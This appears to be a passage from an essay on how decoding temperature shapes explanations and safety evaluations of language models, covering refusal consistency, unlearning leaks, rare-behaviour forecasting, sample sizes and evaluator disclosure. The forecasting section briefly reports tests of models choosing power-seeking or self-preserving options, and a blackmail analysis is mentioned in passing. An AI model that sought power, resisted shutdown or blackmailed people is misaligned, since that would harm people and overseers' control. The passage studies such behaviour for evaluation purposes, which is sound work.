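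Robert Kane goes further and argues that people can make undetermined choices freely and for reasons. The problem, as Kane describes it in *Free Will and the Dialectic of Selfhood* (2009), is to explain how such a choice could be more than "spinning a wheel in one's mind". His best-known example is a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting who sees an assault. She has reasons to stop and reasons to go on, and nothing determines which she will do. Whichever she does, she does for reasons she already had.

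The philosopher Vicens proposes a variation, quoted in *Kane is Not Able*, in which it is undetermined which of two reasons the person acts on. This resembles the refund assistant with two possible openings, where a random draw determines whether the reasoning starts from the customer's loss or the return deadline. If the assistant approves the refund after discussing the loss, the draw helps explain why the loss prevailed, but the loss is still part of the explanation.

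Kane calls choices like the businesswoman's "self-forming actions" and contrasts them with actions that follow from a character the person has already formed. Without the bereavement, the model's response to the large-shift request is close to the second kind, with a 99.3% chance of refusal at T = 1. Mentioning the death lowers that chance to 62%, which makes the response more like a contested choice. Under greedy decoding, the response is fixed in both versions.

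This doesn't make the assistant responsible in Kane's sense, which requires people to have formed their characters partly through their own earlier choices. Developers choose a model's training text and rewards. The businesswoman also makes an effort and cares about the outcome, and Keshet disputes that a model does anything comparable. Kane's account is controversial even when applied to people, and it supports only the narrower reply that a random final step doesn't by itself rule out acting for a reason.

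### Which entity has the reasons?

So far "the assistant" has been a convenient name for whatever gives the answer. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than to an abstract model or a piece of hardware. He calls it a quasi-agent with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, terms that leave open whether it has a real mind.

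Beckmann and Butlin set out Chalmers's reasons for denying that we talk to the model. A model is a mathematical function that need not be running anywhere, it doesn't change during a conversation, and its behaviour varies too much between contexts to fit one set of beliefs and desires. Chalmers also expects a conversational partner to process what we say and produce the replies. A network needs a decoding rule to produce a reply, so this last requirement seems to favour including the rule in any description of the partner, although Chalmers's argument isn't about decoding.

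Chalmers's view also answers the objection that naming the setting turns one agent into many. Some services switch models during a conversation, and Chalmers holds that the conversation partner stays the same as long as each model takes over the conversation so far. If the partner can survive a change of model, it can presumably survive a change of temperature, so the assistant that explains a refusal at T = 0.5 could be the one that refused at T = 1. Beckmann and Butlin think a change of model does bring in a new individual, but they identify the individual with the model as it runs in one conversation, and a new temperature need not interrupt that run.

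There are still many agents on Chalmers's view, because each conversation has its own. If a tester runs the near-tie message a thousand times, a thousand short-lived agents each give one answer. The approval rate is a property of the group, and we use it to draw conclusions about the agent that answered the customer. Doctors do something similar when they use a trial to explain one patient's recovery, though the thousand runs are much more alike than patients are.

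Jonathan Birch thinks the lasting conversational partner is an illusion, because data centres in Vancouver, Virginia and Texas might each process part of one conversation. He allows that a single processing step could have mental states. If only single steps could have reasons, we could attribute reasons for only one token at a time, which is where the log-odds measure works best, and nothing would have a reason for a whole chain of thought.

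In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) reply that Birch looks for the partner in the wrong place. They argue that a character emerges from the exchange between user and model, and plausibly has mental states if attributing them lets us predict the conversation efficiently, accurately and robustly. This standard could make some attributions depend on temperature. Knowing that the assistant "gives weight to bereavement" helps predict its answers to large-shift requests at T = 1, but not under greedy decoding, because the assistant then refuses them all.

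### Disputes over fact and over wording

People who hold any of these views can agree on every probability for the two refund customers. They can also agree on further tests, such as checking whether a bereavement helps customers of a real reasoning assistant at both T = 0.6 and T = 1, or whether the assistant also approves refunds when only a phone battery has died. If they disagree about the results, more runs can settle the disagreement.

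Beckers can count the assistant at two temperatures as two models because the output probabilities differ, and an engineer can count it as one because the weights are the same. Both can still make the same predictions about its answers to customers, so more runs would not settle the question. Much of the disagreement over whether to always or never name the setting is also about wording. For the large-shift customer, "the bereavement counted heavily" is true of the shift in the scores, and "the bereavement made no difference" is true of the greedy output.

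The dispute with Keshet, by contrast, is substantive. It concerns whether anything in a model can treat a fact as a reason, and whether a conversation contains someone with interests of their own. The answers would affect whom we hold responsible and whom we might harm, but we can't find them by changing the temperature. Keshet holds that responsibility stays with the people and institutions that design, deploy and use the system. In the shop, that includes whoever chose greedy decoding, which makes the system refuse every customer like the one with the expensive item.

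The wording still matters to that customer, who may conclude that the assistant ignored the bereavement if the shop replies that it made no difference. The shop could say instead that its assistant always gives the top-scoring answer, and that the bereavement raised the score for approval a lot, but not enough to make it the highest. This explains the setting in words the customer can understand, and the shop doesn't have to decide whether the assistant has a mind.

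## What can a safety evaluation run at one temperature establish?

Developers, governments and outside researchers run safety evaluations to find out whether a model does something harmful, such as helping with a dangerous request. They may want to know how often the model does it, or why. In the shop, a tester might count how often the assistant approves requests it should refuse, or check whether a mention of bereavement leads it to approve them. With enough runs at one temperature, the tester can answer either question for that temperature. But the answer can mislead people who apply it to a product that runs at another temperature, or who use it to choose a fix.

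### How consistently models refuse

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how consistently small open models refuse or comply with harmful requests. Four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered 876 requests from two public collections, at four temperatures and with five random seeds at each. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled every response as a refusal, partial help or compliance. The table gives the share of requests whose five responses at a given temperature did not all get the same label.

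| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

These rates depend on the number of seeds. A model that refuses a request 95% of the time will refuse it five times in a row 77% of the time, so a test with five seeds will usually miss the other 5%. The rates also depend on the mix of requests. Requests for copyrighted text were the least stable, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm fell below Larsen's threshold for stability. Much of the inconsistency may come from requests where it is unclear whether the model should refuse.

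Seeds should make no difference under greedy decoding, so the flips at temperature zero come from numerical differences between runs and from the judge. Qwen 2.5's five greedy responses were identical, character for character, on 154 requests, but the judge gave them different labels on 9 of those requests. The judge therefore caused at least 9 of Qwen's 81 flips at temperature zero, and if it was equally inconsistent on all 876 requests, it could account for about 51. For Llama, the judge gave identical responses different labels on only 1 of 643 such requests. Larsen ran the judge at its default temperature of 1, so the judge's decoding setting also affected the evaluation's results.

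Inconsistent models are also not necessarily more dangerous. The models complied least often at T = 1, in 3.0% of responses. Larsen warns that they may not have been safer, because responses at that temperature may be less coherent and fail to engage with the request. Even so, the figure weakens Larsen's advice to use low temperatures where safety matters. A low temperature makes a model more predictable, but if compliance is the top-scoring response, greedy decoding will produce it every time.

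Larsen also tested how reliable a single response is by comparing it with the majority label of five responses at the same temperature. For Llama 3.1 8B, with a larger Llama model as judge, the two matched 98.7% of the time at temperature zero and 90.3% at T = 1. These rates are inflated because the single response is one of the five. The majority label also hides how often the model helps with dangerous requests, which is what a safety tester most needs to know. If a model helps in two runs out of five, the majority label is still "refuse". Larsen recommends one sample under greedy decoding and more at higher temperatures, which is reasonable advice for recovering the majority label but not for estimating how often the model helps.

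### What greedy tests of forgetting miss

Some of the clearest evidence about greedy tests comes from unlearning, in which developers train a model further so that it stops giving out certain information, such as private data. In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) examined a Llama 2 model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. Greedy answers suggested that the training had worked, but when Scholten and colleagues sampled many answers to each question, some contained the supposedly forgotten keyword. For 38% of the questions, the upper confidence bound on the leak rate was above 10%.

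The upper bound on a model's leak rate can be higher than the rate measured in the samples. With 28 samples, the bound would exceed 10% even if none of them leaked anything. Greedy decoding can't provide a bound for a model that users will sample from, because it shows only one of the possible answers.

On another test, which used invented author biographies, the average leak under sampling matched the greedy result for two unlearning methods, but the greedy result did not show how much the responses varied. Scholten and colleagues also applied their method to harmful requests. They sampled 1,024 responses from each of three models to a single request, and each model's sampled responses were more toxic on average than its greedy response.

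*Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) measures the expected leak from the most revealing of k responses. The leak rose sharply with k for almost every unlearning method tested. Yet the methods generally ranked in the same order at every temperature, top-p and k, and greedy decoding gave that order too. A greedy test may therefore be good enough for choosing between methods, even if it can't show that the chosen method works.

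Looking at the worst of many responses can also make a model seem to retain more than it does. One test question asks which bus route will replace route 666. After unlearning, three models gave irrelevant greedy answers, but the worst of 64 samples at T = 0.2 contained the correct number, 669. The worst of 64 samples from a comparison model retrained without the news article also contained it, presumably because 669 is close to 666. A tester who counts rare leaks needs such a comparison to know how many would have happened anyway.

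### Behaviour that never appears in the test

Suppose a tester runs a prompt 100 times and the harmful behaviour never appears. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing nothing in n independent runs is (1 - p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves reasonably open, at 95% confidence:

upper bound = 1 - 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 100 clean runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is 2.95%. The bound is close to 3/n for any large n, so a thousand clean runs are still consistent with a failure rate of about 0.3%, and ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs. The formula that Scholten and colleagues use for yes-or-no leaks gives the same bound when the count is zero. These bounds don't apply under greedy decoding, where a hundred identical responses count as only one observation.

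The bound also applies only to the temperature of the test, and rare behaviour is especially sensitive to temperature. Suppose a harmful one-token answer has a margin of -10 against a refusal, and users send the prompt a million times a day. The model would give the harmful answer about once every 17 days at T = 0.6, about 45 times a day at T = 1, and about 6,700 times a day at T = 2. A developer who ran the prompt a million times at T = 0.6 would probably never see the harmful answer, but a product released at T = 1 would still produce it daily.

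Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, offer a way to look beyond the size of the test. Instead of recording only whether a query produced the behaviour, they estimate the probability that it would, which they call its elicitation probability. They then fit a line to the ten highest values in the test, using a transformed scale, and extend it to predict the riskiest query in a much larger set. The line relates these two quantities:

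-log(-log p) and log n

Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a one-in-a-million probability of producing an unsafe response, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000. The base-10 logarithm of the probability has shrunk in magnitude by a third, from −6 to −4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with every tenfold increase in the number of queries, the riskiest of 10,000 will have a probability of about 0.2%, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1.7%, even though no query in the original test would have looked worrying.

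Jones and colleagues tested requests for dangerous information, using 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. That margin is wide, but a simple count of zero would have given no forecast. Across their settings for this kind of forecast, the method underestimated the worst query's risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they encourage a developer to release a model too early.

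They also forecast whether a model, given two options, would choose the power-seeking or self-preserving one when a system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, gave it various jobs and personalities. A forecast needs a decoding setting, just as a measurement does. One measure counts a system prompt as causing a misaligned choice only if that option's probability exceeds 0.5, which is when greedy decoding would select it. Their measure of total risk from harmful requests instead assumes one sample per query at T = 1.

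Jones and colleagues assume that the queries in the test resemble those in deployment, and the largest deployment they simulate is only about a thousand times the size of the test. Changing the temperature would also invalidate a forecast, because it would change every query's elicitation probability.

### When a test is meant to guide a fix

Suppose the shop decides that bereavement should not affect refunds, because it can't check whether customers are telling the truth. The assistant samples at T = 1, but the tester uses greedy decoding. The tester therefore reports that the bereavement was decisive in the near-tie case and had no effect in the large-shift case.

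The shop responds by adding a stricter reminder about the return deadline, which makes the assistant stricter with everyone by lowering every margin by 0.2. The near-tie margins are now -0.3 without the bereavement and -0.1 with it. The greedy answer is "Refuse" in both cases, so the test shows no remaining effect. At T = 1, however, the bereavement still raises the chance of approval from 42.6% to 47.5%. The reminder barely changed this effect, which was 5.0 percentage points before and is 4.9 points now.

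The mistake in the large-shift case would lead the shop to overlook the bigger problem. Staff would see the assistant approving 38% of these customers' requests and, having ruled out bereavement as the cause, might blame the way it handles expensive items. A fix that made the assistant ignore bereavement would cut approvals from 38% to 0.7%, but the shop might discard it as useless because the greedy test would show "Refuse" both before and after.

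Testing at T = 1 would be just as misleading for a shop that decodes greedily. The tester would report a 5-point effect for the near-tie customer and might dismiss it as minor, although it would decide the outcome for every such customer in that shop. Developers also can't infer from the blackmail analysis, which used only T = 0.7, whether discouraging a model from writing about survival would be as ineffective at another temperature.

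For one-token answers, a fix should bring the shift to zero, so that the bereavement has no effect at any temperature. A fix that changes only the margin moves the effect to other customers or other temperatures. In the example, the reminder removed the greedy flip for the near-tie customer, but it would have created one for any customer whose margin was 0.1 before the reminder. That customer's margin is now -0.1 without the bereavement and 0.1 with it.

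### How many runs a comparison needs

To detect a consideration's effect under sampling, a tester has to compare two approval rates. The usual target is 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of a given size at the 5% significance level. If p is the approval rate without the bereavement and q is the rate with it, the number of runs needed for each version of the message is roughly:

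n = 7.85 × (p(1 - p) + q(1 - q)) / (q - p)²

The number 7.85 is approximately (1.96 + 0.84)², where the two terms come from the chosen significance level and power. The formula gives these figures for the two refund customers.

| Temperature | Runs per version, near-tie | Runs per version, large-shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15 | 1,165 |
| 0.5 | 390 | 22 |
| 1 | 1,570 | 14 |
| 2 | 6,280 | 19 |

With 100 runs per version, a tester would probably find only the large-shift effect at T = 1 and only the near-tie effect at T = 0.1. A finding of no effect can therefore mean that the test had too few runs to detect the effect at that temperature.

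The formula underestimates the number of runs needed when samples are very small. With 14 runs of each large-shift message, Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, would detect the effect only about 62% of the time. Reaching 80% takes 18 runs of each. Measuring the size of an effect takes many more runs than detecting it. If the assistant approved 5 of 14 requests with the bereavement and none of 14 without it, a 95% interval for the effect would span about 7 to 61 percentage points. Measuring the effect to within 5 points would take about 370 runs of each version.

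Two methods reduce the number of runs needed to study a small effect. Using the same random draws for both versions cuts the near-tie comparison to about 150 pairs, and for a one-token answer, the effect can be computed from the logits without any repeated runs. Neither method is available for most commercial reasoning models.

Even with 1,570 runs of each version, the tester would learn about only one message. The tester can better estimate the average effect on bereaved customers by using many messages with fewer runs of each. Suppose the true effect varies between messages with a standard deviation of 15 points, and the tester can do 1,000 runs of each version. With typical approval rates, using 100 messages ten times each gives a standard error of about 2.5 points, compared with about 5 points for ten messages used 100 times each. In February 2026, NIST, the US standards institute, published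 a report on statistical models that separate variation between prompts from variation between runs, with data from 22 language models.

### A protocol and what it costs

A test of whether a consideration affects a model's output could follow these steps:

1. Run the prompt with and without the consideration at the setting the product uses, including its system prompt, reasoning effort and cut-offs.
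2. Repeat the comparison at a second setting. If the product samples, use a lower temperature such as 0.5. If it decodes greedily, use T = 1.
3. At both settings, also replace the consideration with neutral text of the same length. Under greedy decoding, rerun the unchanged prompt as well.
4. For each setting, report both rates and the difference between them, with a 95% interval.
5. State the temperature, top-p, top-k, the order in which the software applies them, the seeds, the number of runs, the software or provider, and the date. If a language model labels the responses, state its settings too.

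Testing at a second temperature shows whether the effect occurs only at the first. A large-shift effect of 37 points at T = 1 and 27 points at T = 0.5 supports a broader claim than either figure alone, but not a claim about greedy decoding. If the provider fixes the temperature, the tester can't run the second test and has to limit the claim to the product as deployed.

For the near-tie message, the comparison would take 3,140 runs at T = 1 and another 780 at T = 0.5. If the assistant writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning per run, about the average in Luo and Chen's tests, the total is about 39 million tokens, not counting the neutral versions. In its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, lists the model at $3.48 per million output tokens. At that price, the near-tie test would cost about $140. By comparison, Larsen's whole study produced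 at most 36 million tokens, because it capped each of its 70,080 responses at 512 tokens.

Spending $140 on one important question is easy to justify, but the same test on 876 prompts would cost about $120,000. Tests of agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, cost even more. CAISI allowed a million tokens per task on two of its benchmarks, counting input tokens at less than full weight. If every run used that full allowance, the near-tie comparison would cost about $14,000 for a single scenario.

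A cheaper plan is to screen all the prompts first, with perhaps 30 runs of each version at the deployed setting, which would cost about $1,800 for 876 prompts. The screen would reliably detect only effects of about 35 points or more. At the 5% level, it could also flag up to about 44 prompts on which the consideration made no difference. The tester would then rerun the flagged prompts and report only the new results, because effects that stand out in a small screen tend to be exaggerated.

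Testing at a second temperature is the easiest part to drop when the only question is how often one product misbehaves, because the money could go to more prompts or more runs at the temperature customers use. A second temperature is much more valuable when the tester wants to explain the behaviour or recommend a fix, or when other people will run the model's weights at temperatures they choose.

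### What evaluators disclose

Government guidance already calls for much of this information. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, including the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Its *Best Practice* (2026) recommends that evaluators document and justify their temperature, top-p and top-k, run several trials per item, and report uncertainty. It also recommends calculating in advance how many test items they need, while weighing the cost.

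The guidance mainly covers capability tests, which measure what a model can do. It explicitly excludes tests of refusals and "propensity evaluations", which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. The decoding setting matters most here for these excluded tests, since a bereavement's effect on refunds is a matter of propensity. For tests of agents, the guidance refers readers to other documents, including an example protocol from the evaluation group METR and a draft by NIST.

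Some of the advice on capability tests from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science would also apply to safety evaluations. Drawing on work by the UK AI Security Institute, the network tells evaluators to adjust prompts and settings on one set of items and report results from another. Otherwise, someone who tried five temperatures and published the most striking result could mistake luck for a real effect.

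NIST's draft AI 800-2, on which CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until March 2026, covers automated benchmark tests. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) objects that the draft treats the number of trials per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, and they use five per task themselves. They point out that two models can have the same accuracy even if one always fails the same tasks and the other fails different tasks each time. Five runs can reveal that difference across a large benchmark, but they are weak evidence about any single task, since a model that passes a task all five times could still have a failure rate of up to 45% on it, at 95% confidence.

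Published evaluations often name a setting without giving its value. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports using "developer-recommended settings" for temperature and top-p, as does CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation. A reader has to look up the developer's recommendation, which may have changed since the test. The two values would fit on one line of the GLM-5.2 assessment, which is otherwise detailed. It describes the hardware and number format, gives standard errors for its capability scores, and lists the safeguards active in each test.

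Similarly, Digital Applied (2026) reports that the coding scores in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are generally averages of five trials with "default sampling". The default is sensible because most users get it, but the phrase has the same drawback as "developer-recommended". Evaluators also need to match more than the temperature. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on its own website, the safety instructions in the system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests. A test without those instructions would have underestimated how safe the website was at any temperature.

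An outcome that never occurs in a small sample may still have a true rate well above zero. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of ten tasks that involved developing software exploits. If we treat those tasks as a random sample of such work, the refusal rate could still be as high as 26%. CAISI also found that Kimi K3 achieved the most serious kind of exploit in none of 41 samples, so its success rate on similar tasks could still be as high as 7%. Both bounds apply only at the settings CAISI used.
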